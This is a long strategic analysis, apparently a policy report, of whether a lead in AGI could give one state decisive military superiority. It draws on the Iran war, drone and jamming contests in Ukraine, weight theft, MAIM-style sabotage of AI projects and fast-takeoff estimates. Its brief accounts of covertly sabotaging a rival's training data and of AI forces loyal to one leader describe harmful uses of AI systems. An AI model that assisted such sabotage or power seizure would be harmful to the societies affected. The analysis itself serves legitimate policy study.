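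Iran should have been an easy case for superior force, because it had no nuclear weapons, its air defences failed within weeks, and no great power fought on its side. AI helped the attackers find and strike targets such as launchers, ships and factories faster than any earlier force had, but it could not identify targets whose destruction would make the next government agree to terms. For a leading state that wanted only to stop its rivals' AI programmes, the nuclear dispute is the most relevant part of the war. Washington made a narrow demand about one technology, backed it with weeks of bombing and a blockade, and after nine months still had no settlement.

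The war with Iran is weaker evidence about what a determined conqueror could do. The United States did not invade, so the war did not show whether an army could have reopened the strait by seizing the coast, or replaced the government. Few other states could control a waterway that the whole world needs. The targeting software was also far short of AGI, and the blockade may yet produce a deal. President Trump contrasts the war with Venezuela, where American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and which he says the United States "won" in a day. Superior force sometimes brings quick results, but it has not done so in Iran, where the United States had a similar advantage, and no one could have predicted the difference by measuring the gap in weapons.

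### Machines as soldiers and administrators

The best reply to the sceptics is that all these occupiers depended on people. Soldiers die, and voters tire of losing them. Few foreign officials speak the local language, and local recruits desert or take bribes. A state with AGI could send machines that patrol all day, speak every dialect and never change sides. AI could also monitor an entire country's messages and movements, making it very hard for a resistance to organise in secret. Fearon cites a study of AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that a leader might command robot and drone armies and an AI workforce loyal to one person. Their study concerns seizing power at home, but such forces could also be used abroad.

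The number of robots needed would limit robotic occupation for some years. By Quinlivan's rule of 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, securing Iran's roughly 90 million people would take 1.8 million soldiers. If one robot working around the clock replaced three soldiers, it would take 600,000 robots, slightly more than the 500,000 humanoids a year that the present supply of precision gearboxes allows. The same calculation for China's 1.4 billion people gives more than nine million robots, or about 19 years of production at that rate. Cheaper drones and cameras could replace many of the humanoids, and the gearbox supply will grow, so occupying a small country would become feasible long before occupying a large one.

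Replacing soldiers with machines would reduce public opposition to casualties, but not opposition for other reasons. The deadliest attack on American soldiers in the Iran war, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six. Opposition at home grew anyway, largely because the war raised fuel prices, and in November the Republicans lost control of Congress. Robots would not have lowered the price of oil unless they could have cleared the mines and held the coast. Occupied people could also stop working, although this would matter less to an occupier whose machines did the work. A country occupied by machines would have strong reason to try to strike the occupier's homeland, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, which Fearon expects AGI to make easier to obtain.

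The reply is therefore strong against the evidence from Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where patience, manpower and local knowledge ran short. It is much weaker against the auction, because a nuclear-armed government has as much reason to raise its bid when invaded by robots as when invaded by people. It also depends on a leading state being willing to build an army that obeys whoever controls it, though the ministers and generals who would have to approve that army could be among the first people it was used against.

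## How rivals respond: counter-weapons, copying and sabotage

Rivals look for ways to counter any advantage that starts to hurt them. Weisiger argues that a technology giving one side a significant edge becomes the obvious target for the other. Using the technology also helps the leader's rivals, because each use proves that it works and leaves evidence of how. The bombings of August 1945 showed every other country that an atomic bomb was possible, which American scientists had had to find out for themselves.

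A rival can build a counter-weapon, copy the leader's AI, enlarge its arsenal and find allies, or try to sabotage the leader's AI project. Some of these responses are much faster than others. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have sometimes countered each other's drones within weeks, while a large nuclear build-up takes most of a decade.

### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to an operator. A jammer transmits interference on the same frequencies, so the drone can no longer make out its instructions. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that exploits the way some jammed Russian drones turn back to the last place with a good signal. The unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also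 made drones fall to the ground by sending them a false command to reconnect to their operators.

Engineers can answer jamming by switching frequencies or by doing without the radio link. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries its video and commands, so radio jamming doesn't affect that link. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones have risen from about a fifth to 70 percent of those the National Guard uses. Soldiers on both sides have responded with netting, and the Atlantic Council lists other defences, including radar tripwires, acoustic sensors and, as a last resort, shotguns. In October 2026, Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* described a new Ukrainian fence that snags and cuts the cables.

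Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst at the American research organisation CNA, estimated in summer 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were both developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. David Axe quotes him in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, and describes a case from the following winter. Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under fog in October because most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras that could not see through it. Ukraine fitted thermal cameras to many of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the year. By then the fog attacks had already hastened the collapse of Pokrovsk's defence.

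In 2026 the contest shifted to long-range drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia then launched about 350 faster, jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and a growing share of its drones got through. Ukraine's response took about four months. By late October it was shooting down more of the jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

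These times make the responses look somewhat faster than they were, because they leave out much of the development. Thermal cameras were already on sale, and Russia had been preparing its jet-powered drones while Ukraine was scaling up its interceptors. Fibre-optic drones, which Russia began using in 2024, posed a newer problem, and more than two years later armies still have no reliable defence against them. If AGI produced unfamiliar weapons, the fibre-optic case would probably be the better guide to how quickly rivals could respond.

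A counter-weapon can also fail for lack of parts. According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, making it harder for Russian units to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

Peacetime forces adapt much more slowly. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), written after a visit to Kyiv in autumn 2025, attributes Ukraine's speed to short feedback loops between front-line brigades and the workshops that supply them. European forces lack these loops. When Russian decoy drones entered Polish airspace that autumn, the defenders fired rockets costing $1.2 million each. Axe puts the American development cycle at three or four years. A follower at peace may therefore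 need years to develop a response that Ukraine would develop in months.

How much this matters depends on how often the leader produces something new. If it fields a new kind of weapon every r months, and the follower needs c months to counter each one, then on average

weapons without an answer = c / r

If the leader fields a new weapon every three months and the follower needs three months to counter each one, the follower always faces about one weapon it cannot counter, which is roughly the position in Ukraine. If AI let the leader field a new weapon every two weeks while the follower still needed three months, the follower would face six at once. Factories would limit that pace for drones and missiles, but not for software. Russia and Ukraine are close in technology and both have rich suppliers, so their war shows how near-equals cancel each other's advantages, but it is weak evidence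 about a rival that is ten years behind.

### Copying the leader's AI

Copying the AI itself would help a follower more than any single counter-weapon would, because an equally capable model could help it design both weapons and defences. Followers can copy by studying published research or by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. They can also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

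The usual measure of copying is how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. Raschka estimated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so any single estimate depends on its date. Epoch AI instead gives an average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking.

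| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

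Private benchmarks are probably the fairest test, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The difference matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because, at his rate of ten years of technological progress per year, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of progress, and an eight-to-ten-month lead about seven or eight.

Open models' lag also seems fairly stable. The major open releases since 2024 that Raschka lists were 64 to 175 days behind when they came out. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, which would close the gap within a year if it continued. The newsletter Interconnects instead predicts that open models will always be catching up, because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. The record since 2024 fits that prediction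 better.

All these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leader's real advantage could be larger. If the leader stopped selling its best models, followers could no longer distil them, and theft would become a more important way to copy them.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company can keep out. In ascending order, these attackers are amateurs, professional opportunists, criminal syndicates and insiders, leading intelligence services in their ordinary operations, and the same services in their top-priority operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), report that people generally place the AI companies at levels two to three, and they doubt that any company could reach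 level four or five within a few months. A capable intelligence service that badly wanted a model could therefore probably steal it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. In their example, a state whose AI has reached capability level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large gap, and a single successful theft could close a gap of any size.

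How much theft would shorten a lead depends on how often the thief succeeds. If a follower stole the newest model every six months and needed a month to get it running, it would be one to seven months behind, and four on average. Open-weight developers are already only about four months behind, without any known theft of weights. Theft would matter most if AI research sped up sharply in secret, because a follower relying on ordinary copying would then be much further behind.

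The leader can make theft harder. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. If the data centre's controls limited a thief to one megabyte a second, copying the model would take 23 days, which would give the defenders time to notice. AI might also find and close security holes faster than spies could use them, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more. The thief also needs chips to run the model and engineers who can improve it. A rival that stole the model but had only a tenth of the leader's chips could run far fewer copies of it.

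### More warheads and more allies

A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent can build more weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 320 warheads in January 2020 and about 600 in January 2025. By then China had also finished, or nearly finished, about 350 new missile silos. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that it still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear deployments expired in February 2026.

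Russia already had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile in January 2025, so it has put more effort into new ways of delivering them. President Putin presented several of these weapons in 2018 and justified them by citing the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences. Avangard, a warhead that manoeuvres as it glides towards its target, entered service at the end of 2019. In October 2025 Russia announced tests of the Poseidon torpedo and of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

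None of this began as a response to AI, but it suggests roughly how long such a response takes. China took five years to add 280 warheads. Russia took 17 years to put Avangard into service, but it had little reason to hurry because American missile defences could not have stopped its existing missiles.

Extra launchers make a disarming first strike harder. If the leading country has a 95 percent chance of finding each of a rival's 12 submarines and a 99 percent chance of finding each of its 100 mobile launchers, and the errors are independent, it has a 20 percent chance of finding them all. If the rival doubles its launchers to 200, that chance falls to 7 percent. Silos cannot be hidden, but an attacker that aimed two warheads at each of China's 350 silos would use 700, about 40 percent of the warheads the United States had deployed in January 2025.

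Building more weapons fails if the leading state finds a method that works on all of them, such as blocking the launch order. It also works only while a new missile costs less to build than to defeat. If the leading state sees the build-up, it may decide to strike before the rival finishes.

A state can get help from allies sooner than it can build new factories. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi report that a Chinese state-owned company supplied Russia early in 2026 with 46 tonnes of raw material for the carbon fibre in its drones. But outside help can end suddenly. On 1 February 2026, the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. The Institute for the Study of War found that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, while Russian forces looked for substitutes, including networks that relay signals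 from drone to drone. Ukraine also depends on Starlink, and a Ukrainian drone commander quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* warned that many strike crews could lose their effectiveness unless the country found a replacement.

A follower also cannot assume that other states will take its side. A leader in AI could offer its services to the follower's friends, as Aschenbrenner hopes it would. Allies can also become enemies. China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance treaty in 1950, but in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

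### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to try to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, much as Moscow considered attacking China's nuclear program. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would have reason to act even if they doubted that the state could control its superintelligence, because losing control would endanger them too.

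The attacker would have a ladder of options.

| Step | Example | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages through a flaw in their phones | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or making chips fail more often | A disappointing model, perhaps the result of a bug |
| Overt cyber attack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power | An obvious attack |
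| Physical attack | Firing missiles at the data centre | Destroyed buildings |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | The start of a war |

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no state could protect its project well enough to ignore these threats. Defences cannot currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They conclude that MAIM already describes the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them.

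Many of the objections concern when to attack. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, sees no obvious threshold for an attack because he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI capabilities cannot be counted like missiles, and that existing tests are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look just like one that serves customers.

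Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies. They suggest AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. They call this idea speculative, and it would have to work before the crisis came. The leader would have a reason to refuse, since an honest inspection would show its rivals how far ahead it was. Mazarr's gradualism somewhat weakens his own objection, because if no single step gives a state dominance, a rival that waited too long would lose less.

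Attribution is also hard because training runs often go wrong on their own. If a tenth of large runs failed by accident and rivals sabotaged another twentieth, two-thirds of the failures would be accidental. A government might retaliate for an accident or mistake sabotage for a bug. Hendrycks and his co-authors count this ambiguity as an advantage, since covert attacks would cause little diplomatic fallout. That is true when the goal is to delay a project, but deterrence requires the victim to know roughly who sabotaged it and why.

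Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker that only wanted to delay the leader would probably not need to hit that many, because it could concentrate on the few sites that train the largest models. By Sytsma's figures, bringing a new data centre into service takes at least 15 months, five times the lead that Raschka measured. But the leader could move the work to its other data centres and sabotage the follower in return. Sabotage narrows the gap only if it delays the leader more than retaliation delays the follower, and the leader would probably have better hackers.

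Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI down, because better algorithms and chips, and methods for training one model across many sites, will gradually make giant data centres less necessary. They also worry that if the leading country used AI to fix its software flaws and catch spies, its rivals' covert options would stop working and they would have only missiles left.

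The most serious criticism of MAIM is the danger of escalation. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to attack first. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and his co-authors note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

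The history of preventive attack gives some support to both sides. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Attacks on nuclear programmes have hit states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking an American or Chinese AI project would be much riskier. However, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged a number of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers on their airfields in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A limited attack on a nuclear power's most valuable equipment need not lead to nuclear war, although Russia and Ukraine were already at war and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons.

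Preventive attacks may also delay a rival's programme by less than expected. After the 1981 raid, Iraq moved to a larger, secret programme. An AI developer would probably respond similarly, scattering its chips and hiding its best work, which would make the next attack harder to target.

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but would watch them closely, keep pace in AI, and disperse and harden their own data centres so that no attacker could expect to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors want those data centres to stay exposed. The better policy depends mainly on whether one state could suddenly pull far ahead. If it could, hardened data centres would leave the lagging state without its last defence. If not, MAIM would create a risk of war for little benefit. Mazarr accepts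 that a single, profound threshold would change his assessment.

### Warning, time and capability

Each of these responses fails if the follower learns of the leader's advance too late. Harasym and his co-authors blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to anticipate the jet-powered drones despite more than four years of war with Russia. Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone-training project, argued at a Kyiv defence forum in September 2026, covered by UNITED24 Media, that engineers should forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Forecasting a laboratory's unreleased model would be much harder, because rivals could not recover and study it as they can a downed drone. The advance might also be so fast that even prompt warning would leave too little time to respond.

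The follower also needs engineers and factories to build counter-weapons, chips to run a stolen model, nuclear weapons or a protector to rely on, and hackers or missiles to threaten a data centre. The United States and China have all of these. Russia has most of them but far fewer advanced chips, and most other countries have few or none of these capabilities.

The four responses share these needs, so they are not independent. If they were, and each had a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 94 percent. But if there were a 30 percent chance that the leader's advance came without warning, and every response then failed, that figure would drop to 66 percent, and adding more responses could never raise it above 70 percent. A follower would gain more from better intelligence about the leader's AI than from a fifth way of responding.

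## Which of these claims a fast takeoff would overturn

Many of the sceptics' claims depend on delays. Armed forces need years to absorb new AI, factories take years to build, and rivals have months or years to copy the leader or find a countermeasure. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, some of these delays would shrink for the leader but not for anyone else. A fast takeoff would hardly weaken other claims, because they depend on weapons and plans that rivals already have.

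### How AI could speed up its own improvement

AI laboratories improve their models partly by using more chips and partly by finding better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same chips. If AI took over the search for algorithms, each discovery would make the AI researchers smarter or cheaper to run, so the laboratory would get more research out of its chips and find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work.

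Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when laboratories double the total research they have put into it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson posed the question this way in 2025, and concluded from past progress in software that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month rises in step with software efficiency, each doubling takes

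2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |

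A modest difference in r therefore separates a takeoff of about a year from one of nearly two decades.

The calculation leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million brilliant AI researchers with nothing to run them on would discover little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

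software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the AI researchers without adding compute makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. If a laboratory's compute stayed fixed, r would have to exceed about 1.8, instead of 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would lower the threshold, but nobody knows by how much.

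Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on automating the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, the takeoff lasts decades. If only the limits on automation are severe, a country could have AI far more capable than any human while its factories are nearly the same as a year earlier. This is the most important kind of fast takeoff for a military contest.

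### The evidence from 2026

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

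Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would make their later growth look too fast, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help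 other developers, so outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so she puts the figure today at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

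Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and when he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In his formula, AI would have to make labour 7.4 times as productive to triple software progress with fixed compute, but if research compute also tripled, a threefold gain in labour would be enough. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, which is used to make the final model and not to run experiments. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic can get more chips.

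METR's report led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if those humans were the best in the world. They estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

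Their methods give dates more than a year apart. Extrapolating the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, while the full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Their record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dates that shift this much within a year are a weak basis for precise planning, though these revisions moved them earlier.

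Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They point readers to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* as one of the strongest replies to the case for such rapid change.

A fast takeoff is therefore a real possibility, and sceptical arguments that would fail if one happened are considerably weaker than they were in 2024. But a doubled pace is far from a fast takeoff, since a six-month lead would then equal one year of progress at the old rate.

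### A rule for the length of the window

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani said the critical question is how fast AI progress turns into an advantage, compared with how fast the threatened states adapt. This can be made into a rule. Count the months from the day the leader gets a new AI capability. The leader has a weapon based on it once its conversion time has passed. The follower can end the leader's superiority by getting the same AI and building the same weapon, or by fielding a countermeasure. Whichever it manages sooner closes the window:

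window = the smaller of (lead time + follower's conversion time) and (warning time + time to field a countermeasure) − leader's conversion time

Warning time here is how long the follower takes to learn enough to start on a countermeasure. If the result is zero or less, the countermeasure is ready by the time the leader's weapon is.

| Case, in months | Lead | Follower's conversion | Warning | Countermeasure | Leader's conversion | Window |
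|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both convert slowly | 6 | 60 | 12 | 36 | 60 | None (48 − 60) |
| Both convert fast | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 6 (12 − 6) |
| Only the leader converts fast | 6 | 60 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 42 (48 − 6) |
| Countermeasure already in place | 6 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 6 | None (0 − 6) |

If both sides convert slowly, the follower has a countermeasure a year before the leader has the weapon, and if both convert fast, the leader keeps only its original lead. The window is long when the leader converts fast and the follower converts slowly. It would still last 42 months if the follower had equally good AI from the start, so the lead in AI hardly matters in that case. A state that worries only about the gap between its models and its rival's could miss the larger danger that its rival will convert faster.

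Secrecy lengthens the window, and better analysis of existing intelligence is much easier to hide than new sensors or missile defences. If warning took 24 months instead of 12 in the third case, the window would grow from 42 months to 54.

Anthropic's case suggests that warning of a fast takeoff could be slow to arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and evaluators with access to its private data can disagree about this, a foreign government could easily find out months late. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more transparent race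 might be more stable. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the race could get faster without becoming more transparent.

The rule measures how long an advantage lasts but not how large it is, and three years of better drones would not disarm a nuclear power. It also considers one weapon at a time, while a leader whose AI keeps improving would keep producing new ones. If the leader fielded a new weapon every year and each gave it 42 months of superiority, those periods would overlap, and it would stay ahead until its rivals learned to respond faster.

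### Sorting the claims

| Sceptical claim | What a fast takeoff could change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces absorb AI slowly | The leader's conversion time | Most exposed |
| Rivals soon copy the leader's AI | How much progress each month of lead is worth | Most exposed |
| AI helps cyber defenders as much as attackers | The number of flaws the leader finds before anyone can repair them | Most exposed |
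| Rivals can sabotage the project in time | Warning time | Uncertain |
| Factories and trials take years | The leader's conversion time, but only in part | Uncertain |
| Countermeasures cost less than the weapons they defeat | Each side's costs | Uncertain |
| Occupiers struggle to control hostile populations | The supply of robots | Uncertain |
| Dispersed nuclear forces survive a first strike | Little, unless a new way of finding them appears | Most robust |
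| Randomised plans defeat prediction | Nothing | Most robust |

A fast takeoff could overturn the claim about slow adoption, because AI could do much of the work that now causes the delay, or the leader could bypass its old forces altogether. The first and third cases above differ only in the leader's conversion time, which falls from 60 months to 6. Winter-Levy expects much of the delay to remain even if the technology changes overnight, especially for a disarming strike, which would require rehearsing thousands of steps with no room for error. He calls the length of this delay unknowable. He and Lalwani still accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion about nuclear deterrence, and they want governments to prepare for one even if it seems unlikely.

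Claims that rely on cyber defence are vulnerable to a fast takeoff because repairs depend on many offices. A leader that is six months ahead and can mount attacks within a month might have a 15-month window while the follower repairs its networks. If the follower notices the attacks after three months and isolates its most important systems in six months, the window shrinks to eight months. A faster takeoff would give the leader more new flaws to exploit in those eight months without making the offices work any faster.

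Sabotage depends almost entirely on warning, since a missile or a prepared cyber attack can be launched quickly. If the leader's AI went from human level to far beyond it in six months, a rival that needed a year to notice would be too late. But a rival that had watched the largest data centres for years might be able to attack on suspicion alone, which would make sabotage more likely to work and much more dangerous.

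### Copying while the leader speeds up

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that a takeoff need not be sudden to give a decisive strategic advantage. He imagines a "soft takeoff" that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology today.

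Kokotajlo argues that no country dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. In a soft takeoff, a single company could hoard its ideas, and spies would have only months or a few years to steal them. He didn't expect spying and leaks to speed up nearly as much as the technology, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years after the first American test to explode its own bomb. If AI sped up progress tenfold and copying still took four years, the follower would be behind by 40 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

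He later found a serious mistake in his original argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces ten important ideas a year. A company that is three years ahead has 30 ideas that nobody else has. If progress then becomes ten times faster, those 30 ideas put it only about four months ahead. A three-year lead now takes 300 ideas, so to keep its lead the company has to collect 270 more secret ideas while everyone else is also speeding up.

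That is hard if most discoveries are public. If the world now produces 100 ideas a year and the company discovers and hoards 10 of them, it needs 27 years, or nine if it hoards 30. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. On this arithmetic, the company's share would have to rise during the takeoff, which could happen if its secret ideas helped it find more.

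He concluded that slow copying would certainly help the leader, but it was unclear whether it would help enough to offset shrinking leads. He also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had doubted that a company could pull so far ahead. Christiano agreed that a major power might, and that it could eventually win a war "handily", over shorter and shorter timescales as progress accelerated. This is a large concession, because this report is about competition between states.

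So far copying has kept up. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, but open-weight models have stayed about three to four months behind the best public models in general ability. At the doubled speed, a four-month lag equals about eight months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old speed, it would equal more than three years, unless followers shortened the lag by using their own AI to copy faster.

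Rivals could also catch up by theft. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. That would close the gap at the time of the theft, but a thief with fewer chips would fall behind again if compute limits progress. A fast takeoff would therefore cast doubt on the claim that rivals soon catch up, but wouldn't refute it, because the claim depends as much on chips and security as on how fast the leader's AI improves.

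### Production, cost and occupation

A takeoff in software would not remove the time needed for physical production. Even with very fast AI, simulated trials and converted plants, a weapons programme that takes ten years today might still take about 19 months. If a follower had the same AI and ran the same programme six months behind, the leader's advantage would last six months. If the follower had no such AI, noticed the leader's programme a year after it began and then needed three years to build a countermeasure, the advantage would last 29 months.

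Physical production is also easier to see. If the follower spotted the leader's new factories after three months and could field a countermeasure twelve months later, it would be ready in month 15, four months before the leader's weapon. The claim holds if the leader must build something large and visible, but not if it can use equipment it already has. Because such delays matter so much, Fearon suspects that AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry radically more efficient than any other's.

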